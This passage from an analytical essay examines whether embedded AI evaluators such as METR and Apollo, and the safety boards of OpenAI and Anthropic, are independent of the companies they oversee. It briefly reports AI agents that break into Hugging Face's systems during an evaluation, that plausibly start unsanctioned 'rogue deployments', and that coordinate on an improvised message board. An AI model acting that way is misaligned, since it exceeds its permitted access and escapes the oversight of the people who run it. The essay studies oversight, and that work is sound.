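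NRC officials who work away from the plants have also been lenient. In late 2001, the agency's staff suspected that parts of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were cracked, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. Officials at headquarters instead let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that officials had allowed the delay largely because they wanted to reduce the financial cost to the owner, and that the agency seemed to have demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting.

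The officials who accepted the delay didn't work at the plant, so daily contact with its staff can't be the main explanation. They also made their decision while the suspicion was well founded but unproven, which is when leniency of any kind is easiest to justify.

### What proximity adds and what it costs

An embedded AI evaluator, such as the METR staff now working at Anthropic, is in much the same position as a resident inspector. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators stay at AI companies continuously. An evaluator who comes for three weeks has to spend part of that time finding out where to look, while one who stays can learn how the company's systems work, notice changes as they happen, and check whether the company's fixes last.

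Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long-term proximity could threaten evaluators' independence, including by creating close relationships with the company's staff. This threat may grow as the benefit of proximity levels off. For example, an evaluator might notice more of a company's subtle defects each year but become less willing to report them.

| Year at the company | Defects she notices | Share of those she reports | Defects the public learns about |
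|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| 2 | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| 5 | 77% | 55% | 42% |

She is most useful in her third year, and even in her fifth she tells the public more than she did as a newcomer. If she lost only 5 points of willingness a year, she would be most useful in her fourth. Nobody has measured either column for AI evaluators. The Dutch survey suggests that overseers may lose their distance slowly, but the account of the supervisor who saw capture within three weeks suggests that some of the loss can happen almost at once. AI companies also change their systems quickly, so some of what she learned in her first year may be useless by her third.

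Working closely with a company can limit what an evaluator notices, as well as soften her reports. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the US agency that insures bank deposits, argued that supervisors embedded in banks struggle to stay objective because they are "practiced in reviewing management-presented material and reports," Fortune (2016) reported. Similarly, an AI evaluator who reads a company's dashboards every morning may stop asking what they leave out. Asking her to be braver would not help, because she wouldn't be withholding anything she had noticed.

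To protect independence, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded could periodically review an embedded evaluator's findings. This should help if she has described a problem too gently, but reviewers who see only her findings can't notice a problem she left out. They would need her notes and some of the raw evidence. Segarra's case also shows that review by people further away can weaken a finding. An evaluation organisation would have to check for findings that are too soft as carefully as for claims that go too far.

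AI companies are right that bank examiners offer a precedent for embedded evaluators. Banks have hosted examiners for years, and examiners who stay can learn things that a visitor would probably miss. But according to Beim's report, many colleagues of the New York Fed's examiners thought them too deferential, even though the examiners had a public employer and a legal right to information. Embedded AI evaluators work just as closely with the people they assess, and the company can end the arrangement.

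AI evaluators are better placed than the New York Fed in one respect. Confidentiality rules normally keep the Fed's deliberations secret, and the argument over Goldman's policy became public through Segarra's lawsuit and, later, her recordings. METR can publish its conclusions and disclose that a company has redacted something, so outsiders can criticise a weak report. They still can't tell whether an evaluator softened a finding before anyone else read it.

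Professional identity seemed to protect the Dutch supervisors, but it may protect AI evaluators less. A bank supervisor who is proud of her profession belongs to a group that excludes the bankers she oversees. Many AI evaluators think of themselves as AI safety researchers, and so do many of the company staff whose work they assess, so identifying more strongly with that profession might bring an evaluator closer to the company. To get the protection seen in the Dutch survey, she would probably have to identify with evaluators in particular.

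## How close are AI evaluators to AI companies, and does it show in their findings?

AI evaluators publish a good deal about their ties to the companies they assess. METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire are among the best-known, and each is close to the industry in a different way.

### Money, friends and job offers

METR has the strictest rules about money. It takes no funding from AI companies and turns down donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That should make it easier to do without the free tokens it accepts from companies, but it would still depend on them for access to unreleased models.

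Rules about donations don't cover the friendships with company staff that SE Gyges highlighted. They also don't cover METR sharing a research centre, Constellation, with some of those staff.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported a more specific tie in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR disclosed that Anthropic had held job talks with one member of the assessment team and made an offer, which the evaluator turned down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. The studies of patent examiners and rating analysts would have missed this case because they inferred which jobs people wanted from where they ended up working. They could not have distinguished someone who considered an offer and turned it down from someone who never wanted the job.

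Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, accepts donations from AI company employees, which METR would refuse. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted and came from the employees' personal holdings, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. These percentages count only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave, so they exclude gifts from people who had already left, even recently.

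With donations like these, dependence on money is hard to separate from dependence on esteem. Anthropic can't stop the donations, but a donor who dislikes a report about her friends' work can give to someone else next year without anyone asking her to. Much of the donors' wealth is probably company stock, in which case they can also give more when the company does well. Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. It also discloses relevant donations alongside its results, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

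Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against the people they work for. It generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to resemble an established industry (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. A separate team would develop safety products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents. Apollo could then be selling software to AI companies whose models it evaluates.

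Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their earlier work on OpenAI's alignment techniques and announces that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside the company. Joint research is normal in science, and it probably taught Apollo a lot about OpenAI's systems. But the US National Institutes of Health would not let a reviewer discuss or vote on a proposal by her own co-author.

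In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman, who drew attention to this, acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake. If it does, Goodfire might have a financial incentive to treat OpenAI too harshly.

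### Bak-Coleman's two posts

In late 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about conflicts of interest in AI, published the most detailed public criticism of these arrangements. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight had worked for OpenAI, for a research centre with effective altruist funding, and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are also on METR's list of supporters.

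Bak-Coleman then applied a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy. Under the test, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. He thinks many people would. He asks how we would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators got their money from charities in the same circle.

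The oil comparison works well as a point about appearances but less well as one about incentives. Many donors and staff in AI safety got involved because they feared the technology, whereas few oil investors fund people who think oil might kill everyone. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and replies that the structure matters more than any one person's actions. Moving a stake this way does stop the donor from profiting from it, but the charity still has more to give away if the company's value rises, so its grantees still have an indirect interest in the company's success.

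METR's test is good, but METR's staff have to apply it to themselves. People in a close-knit field may not realise how odd some of its habits look to outsiders. For example, hardly any Spanish professors withdrew when they were assigned to judge their own former students.

According to Bak-Coleman, some people involved in the forum replied by pointing him to its standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which discusses independence at length. His second post was about that standard. Besides Goodfire, he gave three examples of ties he thought the standard handled badly, partly because its question about employment covers only jobs held during the evaluation.

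His examples vary in how much they show:

- The METR evaluator did discuss a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this in the assessment itself, so the complaint is about the checklist rather than about secrecy. Bak-Coleman doesn't mention that the evaluator declined the offer or that a colleague reviewed the work.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI along with three other companies. METR's staff page confirms that he works there. A former employee may know where to look for problems, may still have friends at the company, or both.
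- A co-author of Transluce's report on how AI models behave around mental health had earlier consulted for OpenAI on persuasion. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, one of the models that the Transluce report evaluated. The topics differ, but he had some part in OpenAI's own account of a model that he later assessed.

None of this is evidence that the ties changed any finding. Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about whether the public has good reason to trust the evaluators, and undisclosed ties matter to that question even if they had no effect on the findings.

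### A community that includes the funders

An evaluator who doesn't want to join an AI company may still care a great deal about the opinion of effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members work on preventing catastrophes from AI. Many evaluators, their funders and the safety staff of AI companies belong to this movement or to the overlapping field of AI safety research. The good opinion of people in these groups can bring an evaluator grants, collaborators and friends. But their opinion isn't very independent of the companies, because so many of them work there.

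SE Gyges traces METR's connections to Anthropic through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. It is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

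METR's announcements confirm that it spun out of the Alignment Research Center in 2023. Its current financial tie to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving is harder to establish. SE Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut the tie, but says $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's published list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

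Dependence on this community could distort an evaluator's work in different directions, including leniency towards a favoured company. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, and an evaluator might believe that the world is better off if it stays ahead of less careful rivals. She would then feel that she was serving the public by leaving out an embarrassing but uncertain finding. A cooling-off period before evaluators can join the company would not prevent this, because she doesn't want a job there.

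Evaluators could also err in the opposite direction, overstating weak evidence of danger if the community admires people who uncover dangers. Bass (2026) made an extreme version of this charge in a post on X, claiming that METR belongs to a network that depends on Anthropic's success, spreads fear of AI, and then offers itself as the remedy. He also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll," which METR's funding policy contradicts. But even without payment from Anthropic, an organisation whose purpose is to warn of catastrophe may find it easier to raise money when catastrophe looks likely. METR raised its $71 million in the same year that its president testified to the US Senate about AI agents misbehaving, although donors may have been responding sensibly to a growing problem.

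The same evaluator could be both alarmist and lenient, exaggerating the danger from AI in general while understating how much of it comes from Anthropic. A study that measured only how worried her reports sounded could miss both biases, because they might offset each other.

The community could also share blind spots, even if no one in it is biased for or against anyone. Suppose that each of four evaluators notices 60% of a company's serious problems. If their misses are independent, all four together miss 0.4⁴, or about 3%. Now suppose that they learned the field from the same people, so each notices every problem in the half that the field worries about but independently notices only 20% of those in the other half. Each evaluator still notices 60% overall, but together they miss 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. A fifth evaluator from the same community would reduce that only to about 16%.

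METR has chosen to specialise in loss of control, so it would be unfair to call everything outside that subject a blind spot. A worrying blind spot would be a way of losing control of AI that neither METR nor the companies had thought of. Comparing METR's reports with the companies' own could not reveal it, because it would be missing from both.

### The claims METR left out

The clearest sign that relationships affect an evaluator's work comes from METR's own account of its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had shaped the pilot. It also said it had omitted some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

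A commenter on METR's newsletter took this to mean that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR gave a slightly different reason, but it did so in a paragraph about relationships, so the inference was natural.

METR's statement covers only unflattering claims, so it doesn't show whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The report was careful if METR dropped every weak and marginal claim, but lenient if it dropped the unflattering ones and kept some equally weak reassurances, even though METR could defend each omission separately.

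Several weak claims can also matter more together than any one does alone. If METR left out five unrelated claims, each with a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 83%. Nobody outside METR knows how many it left out. METR could have helped readers judge by giving the number, without describing the claims.

METR said that a number of interesting details supporting its main claims were also removed at the companies' request. It did not flag every removal, but mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement.

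The companies, however, had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some reports for approval. The report's main conclusion was also unfavorable to them. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments," groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that could survive serious efforts to stop them.

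However, that conclusion applied to the industry as a whole, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An evaluator probably loses less goodwill by criticizing four companies together than by making the same criticism of one, because no company's staff need take it personally. So the report is better evidence that METR will publish alarming conclusions than that it will single out a company.

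### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has assessed Anthropic several times, with varying severity. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and thought the evidence was generally presented clearly. In May, it was much harsher about a different report, in which Anthropic argued that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

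Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. More importantly, METR said Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

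METR accepted the conclusion anyway. Its own tests since the model's release had suggested that the model couldn't automate key fields of research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

This review is good evidence against a strong form of leniency. METR publicly reported an error that made Anthropic look careless. It also published two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one that accounted for expected changes, and told readers to rely on the first. This prevented Anthropic from making the criticism disappear by fixing the report after a private warning, as companies normally can. METR also questioned Anthropic's focus on full automation, which shows that evaluators can belong to the same community as a company's staff and still disagree with some of their assumptions.

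But a weaker form of leniency could produce the same pattern. Dependence should affect ambiguous conclusions more than findings of clear error. Anyone with the survey data could confirm the miscounted answer, but the overall level of risk was a matter of judgement, and on that METR agreed with the company. In November it agreed again, this time that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. METR would also have written the same things if Anthropic's models were safe and its arguments were poor.

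METR's task was also narrower than a reader might assume. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator can answer the questions it has agreed to frankly without examining the choices that are most convenient for the company.

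### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR challenged Anthropic most sharply on how it described its own progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

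Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but METR criticized it for leaving out the uncertainty. That is a fairly awkward criticism to make of a company that has just given METR employee-like access, because it concerns the company's frankness rather than a technical mistake.

METR's main finding is harder to classify as friendly or hostile. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This supports the argument Anthropic's chief executive had already made in September, when he warned that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down. The finding might also have impressed investors,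 since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

It is unclear what a lenient report would have said. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic might have reported slow progress to make the company's models look safer, or fast progress to support its chief executive's warning and make its researchers look impressive.

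At least in this report, METR's treatment of the evidence counts against the idea that it exaggerates danger. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its estimates of the speed-up from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR published the whole range and said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The public still heard mostly about the central figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that opened with Anthropic working around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

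The redactions limit how much outsiders can conclude. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations," and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. An overseer's sympathies could matter most with ambiguous evidence like this, and nobody outside the two organisations can check how METR interpreted it. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

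Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. Bot Mutiny reported that METR disclosed the change and noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for being open about these pressures, but readers still don't know what the check would have found.

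Apollo has also been open about limits, complaining publicly about OpenAI even though it depends on fees from AI companies. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

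The complaint is weaker evidence of toughness than it appears. OpenAI had agreed in advance that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo was using a right that both sides expected it to use. The complaint also protects Apollo from blame if its evaluation missed something. Reporting a damaging finding about OpenAI's models would be a harder test of Apollo's independence.

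### The missing comparison group

METR's admission about omitted claims suggests leniency, while its reviews of Anthropic suggest the opposite. We can't tell from either how an equally skilled evaluator without these ties would have judged the same material. A critical review shows that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic may still have deserved more criticism than it got.

One critical review should probably change our minds only a little about whether METR is unbiased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unbiased evaluator would publish serious criticism of a badly argued report 80% of the time, and a lenient one 50% of the time. Someone who thought METR equally likely to be either should raise the chance that it is unbiased from 50% to about 62% after reading the May review. The admission about omitted claims should move that estimate less, because both kinds of evaluator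 leave out weak claims, and a lenient one might be less likely to admit it.

METR's work on other companies could serve as a partial comparison. METR's *Updates* page lists eight items that each assess a single company's models, safeguards or risk reports, though it doesn't include everything METR published in 2026.

| Type of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the company's own risk reports | March, May, October, November | None |
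| Tests of how the company monitors its internal agents | March | October |
| Summaries of pre-release evaluations | September | June |

METR focuses more on Anthropic than on other companies, and none of the eight items is about Google or Meta alone. That could reflect a closer relationship, but Anthropic also invites reviews of its risk reports, and companies that don't invite such reviews can't receive criticism from them. Counting criticisms would therefore make the company that invites the most scrutiny look the worst.

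The two tests of monitoring come closest to a fair comparison. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system. Seven months later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An Anthropic staff member had proposed the first test, which suggests that good relations sometimes lead to criticism instead of preventing it. But the systems were different, the second team was larger, and AI agents had changed a lot in between. If the testers had found fewer problems at one company, its system might have been safer, or the testers might have been more lenient.

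A second evaluator could repeat METR's analysis on the same evidence, but would need similar access, which Anthropic gives evaluators partly because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. An evaluator from outside the AI safety community would also help reveal shared blind spots, though any disagreement with METR could reflect differences in expertise as well as independence.

An easier experiment would vary the name of the company. Researchers could write several realistic risk reports with planted flaws, some obvious and some debatable, and have evaluators review them. Half the evaluators would see a given report under Anthropic's name and half under another company's. If evaluators judged the debatable flaws more leniently under Anthropic's name, the evidence could not explain the difference, because it would be identical. Comparing evaluators from inside and outside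 the community would then show whether the favouritism was specific to insiders. The experiment could not reproduce the effect of working beside a company's staff for months, but it would not require access to confidential information.

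## Staffing the safety boards of AI companies

An evaluator such as METR can publish a warning about a model but can't hold back its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some of that power to people who don't work for them.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. By September 2026 the Foundation's board had eleven directors. Eight of them appear in OpenAI's *Our structure*:

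- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Bret Taylor, the chair, who according to Inside Philanthropy also runs an AI start-up
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University

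In July the OpenAI Foundation added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September.

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations. Four months later, he was no longer a member and the committee could delay launches. Fortune (2024) listed D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, and Christiano has since joined them.

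The committee has strong formal powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, it must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so they mostly oversee themselves. The Foundation's board appears to fill its own vacancies, as most nonprofit boards do.

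Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The committee's members are all part-time, however, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. OpenAI delayed a model in September, but the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026) attributed that delay to concerns from OpenAI's researchers, so the committee may not have needed to intervene.

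Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly, by advising the company and electing some of its directors. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors, in Anthropic's words, "in consultation with Anthropic." They have included the heads of global health charities, a national security think tank and an effective altruism organisation.

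At that point the board had seven members. Three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a venture investor. Anthropic had also recruited Jay Kreps, who co-founded a data software company; Reed Hastings of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined them and gave the four a majority. None of the four made a career in AI research.

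| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, which includes Altman | A release, directly |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Apparently its existing directors | Anything, by replacing the Group's directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Nothing directly, but it elects most of the board |

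Shareholders also limit the Trust's power. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 a board with even greater formal power over OpenAI used that power and lost. Three of its six directors worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank.

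That October, Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how AI developers signal their intentions. They praised Anthropic for holding back a chatbot and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. The New York Times later reported that Altman had reprimanded her because criticism from a director carried weight and US regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner has said Altman then misled other directors to try to remove her from the board. He disputes her account.

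The board did not give the paper as its reason for dismissing him in November. Toner testified that Sutskever had come to her with serious concerns, and that the board dismissed him over a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any one act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI also attributed it to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety.

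Brockman quit in protest. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. By March 2024 Altman had also regained his board seat, alongside three new directors whom NTD listed.

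Insiders noticed the problem at OpenAI, as we would expect if insiders make better overseers. The outside directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and Toner told the court she was used to the board not being informed, the Daily Journal reported. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied the documents behind Altman's dismissal. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Without them, the outside directors might have had suspicions but little evidence.

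If dependence weakens oversight, insiders should also have been slow to act and quick to back down. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Three days after Altman's dismissal, he publicly regretted his role and signed the staff letter. Murati privately supported the board's decision while discussing Altman's possible return with him, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Toner and McCauley held out until the final settlement, but so did D'Angelo, who ran a technology company. Sutskever may also have changed his mind because he thought OpenAI was about to collapse.

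Money and power explain how the dispute ended better than esteem does. The board had the legal authority it needed, but it couldn't make people work for OpenAI or make investors fund it. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and the share sale both gave them reason to support him, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

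One dispute among six directors is weak evidence, and it concerned a chief executive's honesty rather than a dangerous model. Staff would probably have less reason to revolt if a board postponed a single release. The directors also weakened their position by saying almost nothing in public except that Altman had not been "consistently candid," which gave employees little to weigh against their loyalty to him.

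### Paul Christiano's appointment

Few people know more than Christiano about the problems OpenAI's committee has to judge. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR's *Paul Christiano* page describes him as a former technical adviser and board member. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left in 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

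Christiano has therefore helped oversee both companies, advised their best-known evaluator and tested models for the government, which shows how few people the field relies on. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will keep his government post but recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Bringing his expertise to OpenAI's committee therefore means he can no longer help the government with some of the work he knows best.

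Christiano's public statements don't suggest that he is eager to please. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify from outside, and it makes sense to judge safety boards the same way. Still, voting to stop a release that former colleagues have worked on for months would be harder than making these statements.

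Christiano's marriage raises a harder question, because Curi reported that his spouse was one of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Curi also reported that, according to a METR spokesperson, Christiano joined the board after the investigation had concluded.

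METR published the investigation on 26 August, and Christiano announced his appointment on 9 September. The spokesperson's statement establishes the order of events, but not when Christiano and OpenAI first discussed the seat. Companies usually discuss board appointments with candidates well before announcing them. If talks began during the investigation, an investigator's spouse was a candidate for the board of the company under investigation. Nothing public suggests that this happened or that it changed the report, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date it first approached him.

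OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee will oversee the company's own investigation of the incident. Christiano may have to help decide whether the outside investigation was thorough enough to rely on. Because of his marriage, he should leave that question to his colleagues.

Christiano's position also helps OpenAI meet an obligation to state regulators. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the Group's board within a year. Christiano is only a non-voting observer there, so he appears to be the second such director. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, so it is debatable whether a newcomer counts.

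Christiano is a good choice for a technical seat. A committee made up entirely of people with his connections would be a bad one.

### Whom to appoint, and on what terms

Most members of a safety board should have careers outside AI and no business ties to it. In the earlier model of an overseer's decision, such people put little weight on the industry's esteem, so they need less evidence before they object. Business ties matter even for people in other professions. Vélez and Vince are bankers, but both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells access to chatbots through an app. Retired people and those with secure posts elsewhere are safer choices, though friendship can compromise the independence of even a tenured overseer, as the Oracle ruling illustrates.

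A minority of members should have deep technical knowledge, because the 2023 board shows how little outsiders may learn on their own. Two experts are much better than one, since nobody else on the board can tell when a lone expert is wrong. They should come from different parts of the field, so they don't share all the same friends and assumptions.

Management should not choose any of a safety board's members. Directors who joined under the current chief executive tend to monitor him less, and only D'Angelo among Altman's ten fellow directors at OpenAI was on the board before the 2023 dispute. That doesn't show that Altman picked the others, but excluding him from the process would remove the suspicion that he did. Boards that choose their own successors, however, may keep appointing people like themselves. A company could let the outside members fill most seats and ask a scientific academy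 to fill the technical ones. It should also allow removal only for misconduct, since independent appointment does little good if someone can dismiss a member for an awkward vote.

Each member should serve one long term, perhaps seven years, with no reappointment. Chinese directors in their last permitted term dissented slightly more often than those who could be reappointed. By contrast, Anthropic's first trustees had one-year terms. But long service gives members time to grow fond of the company, and technical knowledge becomes outdated quickly in AI, so four years may be enough for the technical seats.

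The board also needs its own staff and a budget that management can't cut. Five committee members each working one day a week would need more than six months to match the hours METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic, and they would have no time for other committee work.

With its own staff, the board would also depend less on what executives choose to tell it. OpenAI employees noticed agents using an improvised message board as early as May, two months before the Hugging Face attack became public. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. A committee employee with access to the company's incident logs could have seen the warning without waiting for a briefing.

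Finally, members should record their votes and their reasons. The public learned of the committee's two requests for delay only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Kolter had to testify. Publishing the record immediately might expose security weaknesses or encourage members to perform for an audience, so the board could send it to the attorneys general at once and publish it a year later. The record should include releases that management withdrew after questions from the board, since these would not appear in a list of votes.

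### An example board of seven

Suppose a company appoints a retired nuclear safety regulator to chair its safety board. The other non-technical members are a former judge, an air accident investigator, an epidemiologist who has monitored drug trials, and an insurer's former head of risk. The technical members are a machine learning professor who once worked at an AI company and a computer security engineer. The board has six staff of its own.

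| Decision | How well could it judge? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that exceeds the company's written risk limit, because management says the limit is out of date | Well | The judge and the regulator have heard many excuses for breaking rules |
| Restart tests after AI agents crash an internal server | Well | The accident investigator will ask whether anyone has found the cause |
| Decide whether the chief executive has misled the board | Well, if employees will talk | It is a question about evidence and honesty |
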